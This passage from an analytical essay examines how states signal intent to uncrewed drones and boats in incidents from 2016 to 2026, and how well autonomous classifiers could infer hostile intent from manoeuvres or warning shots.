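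| March 2023: a Russian fighter hits a US MQ-9 | Close passes and dumped fuel | Yes, through the drone's camera | The drone was lost; defence ministers spoke |
| November 2023: an Iranian drone nears the carrier Eisenhower | Radio hails and warnings | Unknown | Nobody fired |
| February 2026: an Iranian drone nears the carrier Abraham Lincoln | Unspecified "de-escalatory measures" | Unknown; Iran reported losing contact | A US fighter shot it down |

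### Did Iran warn the RQ-4?

Early on 20 June 2019, an Iranian missile destroyed an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a remotely piloted reconnaissance aircraft. U.S. Central Command (2019), which runs American operations in the Middle East, put the time at about 23:35 GMT, or 4:05 a.m. in Iran. The two governments agree on the time but disagree about where the aircraft was. An American general said it was 34 kilometres from the nearest point on the Iranian coast, beyond the limit of territorial waters at about 22 kilometres. Iran published coordinates that it said were inside its airspace and announced that it had recovered wreckage from its own waters. A week later, *Letter, 27 June 2019, from the United States* (U.S. Mission to the United Nations, 2019), sent to the Security Council, included a map of the flight path.

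They also disagree about whether Iran gave any warning. In the Iranian Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 20 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative* (2019), Iran's ambassador wrote of "repeated radio warnings" and complained that the drone had switched off its identification equipment. In CGTN's *General: Iran gave 2 warnings before downing U.S. drone* (2019), Brigadier General Amirali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said that Iran sent two warnings, the second at 3:55, and fired ten minutes later because the drone had not changed course. Nobody was aboard to hear the warnings, but Hajizadeh said the aircraft had a system that relayed the signals it received to its operators.

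About six weeks after the shootdown, CENTCOM replied that Iran had been issuing warnings that day but that none had reached the RQ-4, according to *CENTCOM: Iran Never Warned RQ-4 Drone Before Shootdown* (Pawlyk, 2019). American officials had found six occasions, in the 12 hours before and after the shootdown, when Iranian air-defence stations questioned or warned American aircraft on the guard channel, a radio frequency that aircraft monitor for emergencies. The RQ-4 had recorded none of these calls, and no other American aircraft had picked up a warning at the time of the shootdown.

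Both sides may have honestly believed their accounts. More than a dozen American military aircraft were flying near Iran's borders that day. An Iranian controller could have broadcast a warning meant for the RQ-4 on a channel its operators were not monitoring. The drone could have received the call without relaying it, or its operators could have heard it and assumed it was for another aircraft. They could also have understood it and carried on. An air-defence officer watching radar would have seen the same steady track in each case, and Hajizadeh treated that track as a refusal.

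The officer also could not have settled the matter by phone. CENTCOM's spokesman said that the two militaries had no hotline and no direct communication except safety calls on the guard channel. Iran therefore had only the guard channel, and it was unclear whether that channel worked.

Hajizadeh said that an American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard had also entered Iranian airspace, and that his forces chose not to shoot it down. If so, Iran was signalling that it would destroy American equipment but not kill Americans. CENTCOM denied that either the drone or the P-8 had entered Iranian airspace and said that they were on different flight paths. The Russian state outlet Sputnik News, in *CENTCOM Official Claims Iran Never Warned US Before June Drone Shootdown* (2019), noted that CENTCOM's spokesman had not commented on whether Iran had challenged the P-8. Iran announced its restraint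 only afterwards, so it could have spared the P-8 for other reasons and later presented the decision as restraint.

The two governments then gave opposite accounts of the shootdown. The Guards' commander, Hossein Salami, called it a "clear, decisive, firm and accurate message", according to official statements collected by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). President Trump found it hard to believe that the attack was intentional and suggested that someone "loose and stupid" had fired. Vice President Pence doubted that Iran's leaders had authorised it. Washington was offering Iran the excuse that a subordinate had acted rashly, like Schelling's impetuous chauffeur, although Iran insisted that it had meant to fire. The excuse was not very convincing, because Iran had fired at an American MQ-9 drone only a week earlier, but it made it easier for Washington to hold back.

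Trump approved a strike on Iranian radar and missile sites, then called it off. He said he had decided it was not proportionate to the loss of a drone after a general told him that about 150 people would die. The day before, he had said that having a man or woman aboard "would have made a big, big difference". A senior official said planes were already in the air when the order came to stand down, but Trump said they had not yet taken off. The United States imposed more sanctions instead.

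Trump's explanation is unusually direct evidence that the absence of a crew affected a decision about war, though it is one president's account of one decision. But Iran had reason to conclude that it could shoot down an expensive American aircraft without a military strike in response. Pence and the national security adviser, John Bolton, evidently worried about this, since both warned Iran within days not to mistake restraint for weakness.

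### Radio calls, jamming and flares

The roles were reversed four weeks later, on 18 July 2019, when a drone approached the American amphibious assault ship Boxer as it entered the Strait of Hormuz. The Pentagon said the drone had come within "a threatening range". Trump put the distance at 1,000 yards and said the drone had ignored several calls to stand down. Marines on the ship then jammed it with a vehicle-mounted system.

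Iran's deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran had lost no drone and suggested that the Americans had downed one of their own. The Revolutionary Guards released video of the ship and said their drone had filmed it. In the RQ-4 case, too, the side that fired said it had warned first and the other side disputed its account, though the United States had acknowledged losing the aircraft.

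If a ship's crew radio a drone's operator to turn it round and then jam the drone, they may cut the link the operator needs to comply. A drone that loses contact follows instructions set before take-off. Some drones circle or fly home, and others keep going. The crew cannot tell in advance which the drone will do, so a jammed drone that keeps flying towards them might look like an attacker.

In 2022, Taiwan's troops on the Kinmen islands tried to warn drones away before shooting one down. Taiwan governs the islands, which are a few kilometres from the Chinese city of Xiamen. Small civilian drones had begun flying over the troops' positions, and one filmed soldiers throwing stones at it. On 30 August, troops fired flares at a drone over one islet. When it did not leave, they fired warning shots, and it flew back towards Xiamen. Two days later, another drone entered restricted airspace over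 a different islet. The garrison said it had tried and failed to warn the drone away, and troops shot it down over the sea.

Flares are better than radio calls for warning a drone with a camera, because the drone needs no special receiver and a flash beside it is hard to mistake for a message to someone else. Of these eight encounters, the one in which the first drone left after the shots comes closest to a successful warning. The evidence is weak, because the operator may have been about to withdraw the drone anyway, and small drones must soon return to recharge.

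Taiwan could not be sure whom it was warning. The operators might have been hobbyists or people acting for the Chinese state, and whoever flew the second drone may not have seen the shots fired at the first. Asked about the flights, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman defended them, saying there was nothing surprising about Chinese drones flying over Chinese territory, but did not say who was responsible. China took no publicly reported military action over the lost drone.

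### Fuel and a broken propeller

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a remotely piloted American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea. According to the American military, the fighters flew in front of the Reaper and dumped fuel on it several times before one of them struck its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, argues that this behaviour would have violated INCSEA if the Reaper had carried a crew.

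Russia's defence ministry denied any contact. It said the MQ-9 had lost height after manoeuvring sharply, and had been flying with its transponder off in an area Russia had closed for its war in Ukraine. The United States regarded the area as international airspace. The American military then released video from the drone's camera, which shows a fighter approaching from behind, releasing fuel and passing close by. On a second approach the picture breaks up, and when it returns one of the propeller blades is bent.

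The operators could see this signal, at least until the picture broke up, and they could probably guess what the pilots wanted. Russia had announced a closed area and the drone was in or near it, so the pilots presumably wanted it to leave. The operators could not know how far the pilots would go. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said the next day that the harassment had been intentional but that he was not sure about the collision. The pilot may have dumped the fuel only to drive off or blind the drone and then hit it by accident, or he may have dumped it as the first stage of an attack.

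A pilot who tries to ram another aircraft also risks his own life, which is a reason to think the collision was a mistake. Pilots may be willing to fly closer to an aircraft with nobody in it, and this would make such mistakes more likely. A close pass might therefore be weaker evidence of a pilot's intentions when the other aircraft is a drone.

The American and Russian defence ministers, Lloyd Austin and Sergei Shoigu, spoke by telephone the day after the collision. Austin said that flights would continue wherever international law allowed. Russia denied that any contact had occurred, but Shoigu put the fighter pilots forward for state awards. The nominations did not show that he had ordered the collision, but they made it harder for anyone in Washington to treat the pilots as reckless individuals.

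### Seizing the craft

A navy that finds an uncrewed craft in the water can pick it up. China did this on 15 December 2016, about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines. The American survey ship Bowditch was recovering two underwater gliders, slow craft that measure the temperature and saltiness of the sea. A Chinese naval ship launched a small boat and took one. The American crew radioed to ask for it back. According to the Pentagon, the Chinese crew acknowledged the call, said they were returning to normal operations, and sailed away with the glider.

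The glider played no part in the exchange. It could not have recognised the approaching boat as a threat or done much about it. The two crews were within sight of each other when one seized the glider and the other protested, and there was no doubt that the American request had been received.

China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and examined it in case it endangered passing ships. In the same statement, the ministry objected to American ships and aircraft carrying out surveillance in what it called waters facing China. The safety explanation allowed China to return the glider without appearing to give in, while China used the objection to tell Washington what it wanted stopped. China handed the glider back on 20 December, near where it had taken it.

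Iran used a very similar excuse in 2022 when it seized Saildrones, small boats that carry cameras, run on wind and solar power, and can sail themselves. On the night of 29 August, the American navy found a Revolutionary Guards ship towing one in the Persian Gulf. An American patrol ship and a helicopter moved in, and the Iranians let the boat go after about four hours. On 1 September, the Iranian warship Jamaran took two more from the Red Sea. American destroyers and helicopters followed, and Iran released both boats the next morning. Iranian state television showed sailors pushing them overboard.

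Iranian state television said the Jamaran's crew found the boats abandoned in a shipping lane and, after warning an American destroyer, seized them to prevent an accident. The American navy said the boats were operating lawfully and had not been abandoned. In Iran's account, the warning again went to people on a warship, even though the boats could navigate without them.

Three seizures in four days make a misunderstanding hard to believe. The excuse is still more plausible than it would be for a crewed patrol boat, because a boat with nobody on deck does look like abandoned debris. Iran had probably found a low-risk way to object to American surveillance and to find out how quickly American ships would respond. The ships arrived quickly, and Iran gave the boats back without anyone firing.

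### Two drones approach two carriers

On 28 November 2023 an Iranian drone flew within about 1,500 yards of the American aircraft carrier Dwight D. Eisenhower, which was launching and landing aircraft in the Persian Gulf. The navy required drones to stay more than 10 nautical miles (about 20,000 yards) away. *Iranian drone 'took unsafe action' near carrier Dwight D. Eisenhower* (Ziezulewicz, 2023) quotes the navy's statement that Iran had ignored "multiple hails and warnings". The Americans called the drone's behaviour "unsafe and unprofessional" but did not shoot.

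On 3 February 2026 another Iranian drone headed for another American carrier, the Abraham Lincoln, in the Arabian Sea about 500 miles from Iran's coast. This time an F-35C fighter from the carrier shot it down. CENTCOM's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, said the drone had "aggressively approached" the ship with "unclear intent". In his full statement, printed in TWZ's *F-35 From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone (Updated)*, he added that it had kept coming "despite de-escalatory measures". He did not say what the measures were or how close the drone came.

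Hawkins also said that the fighter had fired in self-defence. Many military rules allow this in response to hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force, but he did not say that the Americans had identified any. He described the drone's flying as aggressive and its purpose as unclear. Judging by his statement alone, the Americans considered the drone dangerous enough to shoot down because it would not turn away, even though they were not sure what it was doing. The commander may have had better information than the public statement contains.

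Iran's semi-official news agency Tasnim said the drone was on a routine surveillance flight, filming lawfully in international waters. It called the drone a Shahed-129, while CENTCOM had called it a Shahed-139. Tasnim said the drone sent its pictures back and then lost contact for reasons still under investigation.

Tasnim's account fits three explanations for the loss of contact. The link may have failed before the Americans tried to warn the drone off, in which case its operators may have known nothing about the warning and been unable to obey it. A drone 500 miles out is far beyond the direct range of a radio mast on the Iranian coast, so it would have needed a satellite or some other relay, which could have failed. The American measures may also have included jamming that broke the link. Or contact may have ended when the F-35C's weapon hit. In the first two cases, the drone was flying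 towards a carrier and nobody could turn it round.

The Americans held fire on a drone that came within a mile, so distance does not explain why they shot down the other one. The larger difference was in the circumstances. By February 2026 the United States had sent a large force towards Iran, and Trump was warning that "bad things" would probably happen without a deal. American warships had also spent much of the time between the two encounters defending themselves against drones launched by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. Iranian drones are also a routine sight in the narrow Persian Gulf, whereas the drone that was shot down had been sent to find the ship 500 miles from Iran.

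Two weeks after the Eisenhower encounter, the destroyer Mason shot down a drone that was flying towards it, so the navy was not unusually tolerant in 2023. *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time* (Correll, 2023) reports that officials were not sure whether the ship was the drone's target. The drone came from a part of Yemen held by the Houthis, who were already attacking ships from there. The Eisenhower's crew had visually identified their drone as Iranian, and Iran was not then attacking American warships. The drone's sender seems to have mattered more than its distance from the ship. This is a guess based on only three cases, with little public information about any of them, but it is worrying for anyone designing a system that would judge a drone mainly by its range and speed.

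The shootdown did not immediately lead to a wider clash. Hours later, Revolutionary Guards forces with two boats and a drone threatened to seize an American-flagged tanker, the Stena Imperative, in the Strait of Hormuz. An American destroyer escorted the tanker away, and no one fired. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the shootdown threatened to raise tensions while Washington was warning of military action to get Iran to negotiate, but the White House said that week's talks were still scheduled. By the middle of March the United States and Iran were at war, but nothing in the public record links the war to the shootdown.

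### Encounters during open war

Once two states are fighting, an uncrewed craft near the enemy is a target, and the enemy can attack it without warning or explanation. These cases therefore reveal little about how coercive signals work, though they show how the meaning of the same equipment changes in wartime.

The Saildrones are the clearest example. In 2022 the Americans recovered one by sending ships and waiting. *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (Toropin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American forces opened fire on two boats whose crews were trying to take another. Iranian state media reported an attack on two fishing boats off the same coast and said several fishermen were missing. The Americans still described the Saildrone's technology as commercially available and not sensitive, so they were not protecting a secret. The war had changed how they interpreted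 an Iranian boat alongside a Saildrone and how they were prepared to respond.

A week before, Iran had announced the capture of an American underwater drone at the entrance to the strait. *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026) called the episode a rare glimpse of how militaries use such craft. The Revolutionary Guards said the drone was advanced technology that the Americans had received only in 2025, according to Press TV's *IRGC Navy seizes cutting-edge US unmanned submersible in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). CENTCOM called it an older model that had malfunctioned during a survey. By that account, there had been no contest, and Iran was presenting a breakdown as a show of strength.

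Iran announced another capture on 5 December, this time of an American drone boat, and the Guards warned that they were watching every movement in the area, according to Press TV's *IRGC Navy says trapped and captured US sea drone* (2026). A day later they identified the boat as a Corsair worth more than $1.5 million, according to Press TV's *'Intelligence superiority'* (2026). These details come only from Iranian state media. If the identification is right, the Guards had good reason to fear that the boat might attack. In July the United States had used three Corsairs to attack a submarine and ship maintenance site in Iran, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*.

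Iran has sent out drone boats too. CENTCOM said it had destroyed one before it could lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Jerusalem Post's *CENTCOM destroys IRGC drone boat attempting to mine Strait of Hormuz*. The Americans evidently acted on a judgment about what the boat was for, which a navy at war can do without first giving the operator a chance to turn back.

War can also spill over to countries that are not fighting. On 20 August 2026, Romania sent F-16 fighters against a drone boat a few hundred metres from Neptun Deep, a Black Sea gas project with several hundred people on its platform. A ship finished destroying the boat. In MarineLink's *Romanian Fighter Jets Destroy Marine Drone Near Neptun Deep Project* (2026), Romania's defence minister confirmed that the boat contained explosives and said that Ukraine had denied owning it. The minister did not name an owner,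 but Romania's president blamed Russia.

The Romanians had no obvious operator to warn, and they could not tell whether the boat was an attack, a threat or a stray. Earlier that month, army divers had destroyed two aerial drones found drifting near the same project, and a drifting drone may be there without anyone having intended it. The government could act without knowing, because explosives beside a gas platform are dangerous whatever their owner intended. But it needed to know before deciding how to treat Russia, and it could not tell from the boat.

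### Encounters between two uncrewed craft

Uncrewed craft have begun to fight each other, mainly in the war between Russia and Ukraine. In April 2026 Ukraine said that an interceptor drone launched from an uncrewed boat had shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone (Euromaidan Press, *A boat with no crew just shot down a Shahed*, 2026). On 12 September its navy announced that one of its drone boats had destroyed a Russian one. *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat* (Altman and Ellis-Jones, 2026) describes this as the first such kill but attributes the claim to Ukraine.

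In the Ukrainian account, given in *The first USV duel* (Ozberk, 2026), a Sargan-3000 boat detected the Russian vessel and sank it with a 12.7 mm machine gun on a remotely controlled mount. Footage from the Ukrainian navy shows the shooting. Ozberk leaves open whether it was an unscripted clash or an opportunistic encounter. A person was probably aiming the gun, since that is the usual purpose of a remote mount. The published accounts mention no hail or warning shot. The Ukrainians had no reason to give one, because they wanted to destroy the Russian boat and would have gained little by persuading it to leave.

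No documented crisis has involved two autonomous systems exchanging coercive signals, where one gives a warning, such as a shot across the bows, and the other chooses its response without a person deciding for it. At least one side had people at the scene in the peacetime encounters, and neither side was trying to signal in the fights between machines.

One uncrewed craft could already have tried to warn another without the public learning of it. The two might have met far from any witness, and their owners might have kept the logs secret or failed to notice the warning. The RQ-4 dispute suggests that such an encounter would be hard to reconstruct. People were in charge on both sides, and both governments took their accounts to the United Nations, yet they still disagree about whether anyone told the drone to turn round.

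## How would a machine infer intent from a manoeuvre or a shot?

An autonomous craft would have to use sensor data to recognise a warning directed at it. Navies publish little about the software they use for this, so most of the open evidence comes from academic programs that researchers tested on simulated tracks or recordings of civilian ships. None of these programs controlled an armed craft in a real confrontation. The evidence about how people judge intent comes mainly from two incidents, in 1988 and 2024, in which crewed warships fired at the wrong aircraft.

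### From a radar echo to a decision

Suppose that a fast boat heads towards an uncrewed patrol vessel. The vessel's software would typically work through six steps:

1. Detect the boat by separating its radar echo from the waves.
2. Track it by joining successive echoes into a path, which gives its speed, course and closing rate (how quickly the distance is shrinking).
3. Identify what kind of boat it is.
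4. Compare the path with known patterns, such as the way fishing boats usually move.
5. Estimate how probable each possible intention is.
6. Pass the estimate to a rule that decides whether to carry on, sound a siren, call a person or open fire.

Reifschneider (2026) explains in *When appearance and motion disagree* that even identifying the boat is difficult, because each source of information has a gap. Large ships must broadcast their name and type through the automatic identification system (AIS), but small craft need not, and an attacker can transmit nothing. Radar shows how a boat moves but not what it is, which a camera can show unless somebody has disguised the boat. The Houthis have attacked ships with converted fishing boats, and some of their craft carried dummies that made them look crewed.

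A vessel's label can change how a system interprets its track. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an imagined submarine whose software detects an approaching vessel and tells the officer that it needs more information. If the officer is sure that the vessel is a fishing boat, the software stops treating its course as a threat and applies a collision rule instead.

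*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) presents a program that carries out most of this chain for a combat aircraft watching one other aircraft. Three classifiers examine each second of the other aircraft's movement and radar reflection, then choose among eight types, including airliner, bomber, fighter and missile. Bombers and airliners move alike, so the program can assign belief to the pair instead of choosing one. If a classifier gives 0.45 to bomber and 0.35 to airliner, the program keeps only about 0.06 and 0.04 for the separate types and moves the remaining 0.70 to "bomber or airliner".

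The program then checks whether the distance is shrinking, whether the other aircraft is pointing at the observer, and whether an aircraft behind the observer is heading broadly the same way. It labels a fighter that passes these tests "hostile", and labels an airliner that passes them or a fighter that fails them "suspicious". Because the labels depend on geometry and armament, a pilot making a close pass to frighten someone would get the same label as a pilot about to fire.

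A system can also lose information between detecting something and scoring the threat. *DroneShield-AI* (Bayizere, 2026) reports a fault in a drone-warning system that combined radio, sound and camera detectors. Each detector passed on its confidence in its answer, whether that answer was "drone" or "no drone". When there was only background noise, three confident "no drone" answers produced a threat score of 0.68, high enough for the system's emergency level. Bayizere fixed the fault, but a supervisor ashore who saw only the score would have had no reason to doubt it.

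### Hostile act and hostile intent

Rules of engagement are orders that tell a force when and how it may use weapons. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for American military lawyers, gives the unclassified definitions that the United States adopted in 2005. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against American forces or others they protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Either permits force in self-defence. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and the judgment is based on "all facts and circumstances known to U.S. forces at the time".

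Besides attacks, a hostile act includes force used directly to impede the mission of American forces, and hostile intent includes the threat of such force. A warning shot fits the definition of hostile intent rather well, since it threatens force to make a patrol stop or leave. Read literally, that definition covers many of the signals that states use to avoid fighting. A commander can still answer a warning shot with a radio call, because the rules of engagement encourage de-escalation when there is time. A program that only matched events against the definition would need further instructions to do the same.

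Sensors can supply only part of what the definitions require.

| Evidence | What sensors can measure | What needs context |
|---|---|---|
| A close approach | Range, speed, heading, closing rate | Whether a shipping lane or air route runs that way; whether the craft is able to turn |
| A radar beam | Whether the radar is searching or directing a weapon | Whether the operator is drilling, threatening or preparing to fire |
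| A shot | The flash, the path and where it landed | Whether the gunner meant to miss |
| No answer to a hail | Silence on the channels in use | Whether anyone received the call |
| The political situation | Almost nothing | Recent threats, other incidents, whether the two states are at war |

People have also misread this context. Gaston (2017) describes international forces killing Afghan civilians for coming too close to checkpoints or convoys, running away when troops approached, or tending irrigation ditches. An observer who can treat both approaching and fleeing as signs of an attack has largely decided what the movement means before it starts. A program trained on soldiers' past decisions could learn the same habit.

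Once their government declares an enemy force hostile, American troops may attack it because of what it is, whatever it is doing. A machine following the same rule would still have to identify its target but would not have to infer intent, whereas in a crisis short of war it has to do both.

### Why the same approach can mean different things

Bayes' rule shows how context and sensor data combine. Suppose that a craft makes a close approach in 90 percent of encounters in which it is going to attack, and in 5 percent of those in which it is not. The patrol vessel detects a close approach. The chance that an attack is coming depends on how common attacks were to begin with, which statisticians call the prior:

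- attacks in 1 of 1,000 encounters: (0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 2%
- attacks in 1 of 20 encounters: (0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 49%

In 20,000 peacetime encounters, attackers would make 18 close approaches in 20 attacks, and everyone else would make 999. In 20,000 encounters during a crisis, attackers would make 900 close approaches and everyone else would make 950. A close approach looks the same on radar in both cases, but in peacetime it is almost certainly harmless, while in the crisis there is a nearly even chance that it comes from an attacker.

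Different priors may explain why the Americans tolerated an Iranian drone near one carrier in 2023 but shot one down near another carrier in 2026. An autonomous escort given the same prior for both years would have had the wrong prior in at least one of them.

No sensor on the craft can measure the prior probability that a rival is hostile, so someone has to set it. A staff officer could choose a figure before each patrol, or software could adjust it as reports of other incidents came in. Either method fails if the craft loses contact with its base just as relations worsen, because it would keep using the old figure. A government could also set the prior high to protect its craft, which would make every rival captain who came near look more dangerous.

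A crisis can also make harmless close approaches more common, because states may harass each other more when relations are bad. Suppose the share of harmless encounters that include a close approach rises from 5 percent to 30 percent. If 1 in 20 encounters is an attack, the chance of attack after a close approach is about 14 percent, compared with 49 percent if the share had stayed at 5 percent. A program that raised its prior for attack in a crisis but kept its peacetime figure for harmless approaches would greatly overestimate the danger.

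Programs can also count the same evidence twice. If the craft keeps coming after a hail, the program might treat this as a second sign of attack, as strong as the first and independent of it. Even with the peacetime prior, its estimate would then rise from 2 percent to about 24 percent. But a harmless fault, such as a lost link, can make a drone both keep its course and ignore the hail, so the second sign adds much less evidence than the program assumed.

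### What the classifiers have learned from

Researchers have reported high accuracy at recognising intent, mostly on tracks they generated themselves. Tella, Tiriveedhi and colleagues (2024) did early work on boats that chase or follow others in *Evaluating Neural Networks for Early Maritime Threat Detection*. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) studied ground vehicles in *Multi-Target Behavior and Intent Prediction Under Incomplete Perception*, but their work is relevant because they tested what happens when part of a track is missing.

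| Study | What the program had to recognise | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reifschneider | Attack boats disguised as ordinary traffic | Recorded civilian approaches with simulated attacks added | Flagged 94–95% of direct attacks at 15–20 knots by craft posing as recreational boats |
| Bhutia and colleagues | Hostile, non-hostile or suspicious aircraft | 4,000 simulated flights of 20 seconds | 93% correct |
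| Bayizere | Six kinds of drone intent | Simulated flights | 95% correct; a simple baseline got 90% |
| Tella and colleagues | Chasing, following or moving at random | 300 simulated boat tracks | Up to 100% correct on whole tracks |
| Ma and colleagues | Five intentions of ground vehicles | 40 simulated scenarios | 93% correct, or 90% with data missing |

Reifschneider's data are the most realistic. The test starts with the path of a real civilian vessel, recorded by AIS rather than radar, and replaces the end with a simulated attack run. The program identifies the vessel type from a camera and checks whether a vessel of that type would normally move that way. A check on closing rate caught nearly all the direct attacks, while a check on speed alone caught 12 percent. Reifschneider notes that recorded attacks are scarce and radar tracks of attack boats are not public.

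Reifschneider's combined checks also flagged 12.3 percent of innocent recreational traffic. If 1 in 1,000 recreational-looking boats were an attacker, Bayes' rule implies that fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged boats would be. Such a flag may be good enough to make a guard pick up binoculars, but it would be a terrible basis for firing.

Bhutia and colleagues labelled each second of flight as attacking or not with the same geometric tests that the program later used to make its predictions. The 93 percent they report therefore measures how well the program reproduces its designers' definition of an attack, with the aircraft's type added. It cannot show whether that definition matches what a pilot intends. The simulation also holds airliners to speeds of 75 to 105 metres per second, less than half their usual cruising speed.

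A program trained on simulated data can learn patterns that hold only in the simulation. In Tella and colleagues' data, the target boat always moved east. When they rotated the tracks to point in other directions, two of their four networks barely reached 70 percent accuracy, although one of those had scored 100 percent on the original tracks. The other two did much better. The innocent boats wandered at random, which few real boats do, and the followers were always trying to catch their target. A program trained on these tracks would have no example of a warship that shadows another for a week without trying to catch it.

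Missing data create a different risk. Ma and colleagues fill short gaps in a vehicle's track by projecting its recent movement, and longer ones by finding similar tracks from the past. Without this repair, accuracy on incomplete data fell to 75 percent. But in a crisis, the most important movement may be one that does not resemble the past, and a program that fills gaps from old tracks could replace it with a routine one. At sea the gaps can be large. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of the field, warns that predictions of ship behaviour must cope with sparse and noisy AIS reports.

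Other failures may appear only when a system is in use. Battlefields always vary more than the data used to build and test a system, according to a UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) report described in Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. In one company's demonstration, software that could supposedly tell military from civilian vehicles marked a walking person and a tree as identical targets. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, also for UNIDIR, argues that such weaknesses can affect relations between states, because a malfunction can lead to miscalculation and then escalation.

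Even when the data are good, there is little time to recognise an attack. In Bayizere's simulated flights, the features that distinguish an attack appear only in the last five to eight seconds of a 30-second observation. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 150 to 240 metres in that time. Before then, an attacker and a drone making a menacing pass may look much the same to the program, and perhaps to a person.

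### Was the shot meant to miss?

A warning shot is harder to interpret than a manoeuvre, because it differs from an attack only in where the gunner aimed, and the target can observe only where the shot went. Suppose a shell takes four seconds to reach a ship moving at 20 knots. The ship travels about 40 metres in that time, so a gunner who wants to hit it must aim that far ahead. A shell that lands 40 metres in front of the bow could be a warning, or an attack by a gunner who mistakenly allowed for the ship's movement twice.

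The size of a miss is useful only to an observer who knows how accurate the gun is. If its shots usually fall within 20 metres of the aiming point, a miss of 100 metres was probably deliberate. If they scatter by 100 metres, the same miss could easily be accidental. A second shot does not always make the intent clearer, because gunners correct their aim by watching where each shot falls. A second shot that lands closer is as consistent with an attack as with a more urgent warning.

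One of Bhutia and colleagues' simulated examples resembles a shot that misses. Their program labelled an approaching missile hostile, then relabelled it suspicious once its path turned away from the aircraft. The change was sensible but late, and a craft permitted to fire on anything labelled hostile might already have fired. The program also used "suspicious" for any fighter, bomber or missile that was not attacking. It had no label for a shot meant to make someone leave, so it could not have identified one.

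Programs that predict where a vehicle is going have a similar limitation. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) gives a typical formula for an observer's belief about a vehicle's goal. The observer lists the possible destinations, calculates how much the vehicle's movement has advanced it towards each one, and multiplies the result by that destination's prior probability. This works for a lorry on its way to one of five depots, but not for a fighter pilot who buzzes a drone to change what its operators do next, because the pilot's goal is not a destination.

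An incident in the Red Sea shows how badly an observer could misread the intent behind a missed shot. On 27 February 2024, the German frigate Hessen, which had just arrived to protect merchant vessels from Houthi drones and missiles, fired two missiles at a remotely piloted American MQ-9. Both missed, and the drone continued its mission undamaged. Sprenger (2024), in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*, cites a German report that the drone was flying without a transponder that would have identified it as friendly, and that the frigate had first asked nearby allies about it.

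The Germans were trying to destroy the drone, but if software aboard it had inferred their intent from the missiles' paths, it might have classified the two misses as warning shots. No sensor on the drone could have supplied the facts needed to work out that an ally had attacked it by mistake and missed.

### Senders who know what the classifier looks for

An attacker who knows how the program judges boats can change their behaviour to avoid being flagged. Reifschneider tested this with a boat that stays below the program's limits on speed and closing rate. Staying below them slows the boat, so an attack from six nautical miles takes at least about 31 minutes, which gives the defenders more time to inspect it by other means. However, a boat that seems to be passing by, then turns towards its target at the last moment, may leave them only about a minute between the alarm and the impact.

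Reifschneider also tried to fool the camera with printed patches on the hull. The patches hid the boat from the camera in up to 29 percent of attempts, but none of the 420 configurations made the software classify a hostile boat as harmless. A hidden boat still appears on radar, and a radar contact with nothing on camera is suspicious. Ordinary disguise was a more serious problem and requires no knowledge of the software.

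An adversary may still be able to hide its intent from a program that is retrained after each encounter. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a traveller crossing a grid towards one of five goals while an observer tried to guess which. The observer saw about half of each journey, guessed, then learned the true goal and updated its model. Older methods of deception stopped working as the observer improved. Cao and colleagues' method anticipates how the observer will update. Over 400 journeys, it kept the probability the observer assigned to the true goal lower than the other methods did, though its routes were slightly longer. In a related test with pirates chasing the traveller, captures became more frequent over time, but more slowly than with the other methods.

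The traveller received the observer's full set of probabilities after every journey, whereas a real captain would see only whether the other craft turned, sounded a siren or fired. Even so, a rival that probed a patrol boat to find out where it opens fire would also learn which movements the boat's classifier labels as dangerous.

Coercion makes intent harder to infer because a captain trying to drive a patrol away does not want to look harmless. The captain wants to seem dangerous enough to frighten the patrol but not dangerous enough to be shot at, and one who knew the threat score at which the system fires would stop just short of it. An attacker, who wants a low score until the last moment, could copy that approach up to the same point, and the two tracks would be indistinguishable. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but an automated threat can deter a rival only if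 the rival knows what triggers it.

Some opponents may tamper with the measurements a machine uses to infer intent. Yan, Huang and Kashima (2026), in *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, note that drones may approach restricted airspace by accident or on purpose. They argue that a monitor should allow for possible tampering with its data and should separate a brief risk from a sustained or repeated one. Separating them would help a machine recognise coercive signals, because one close pass might be poor flying, but five by the same aircraft are probably meant as a signal.

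### Would a machine have done better than the crews?

The best-known argument for giving these judgments to machines rests on a human error. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The U.S. Navy's investigation found from the ship's own recordings that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. The ship's Aegis combat system had measured the altitude correctly, but crew members had misreported it. The investigators blamed stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack the crew expected.

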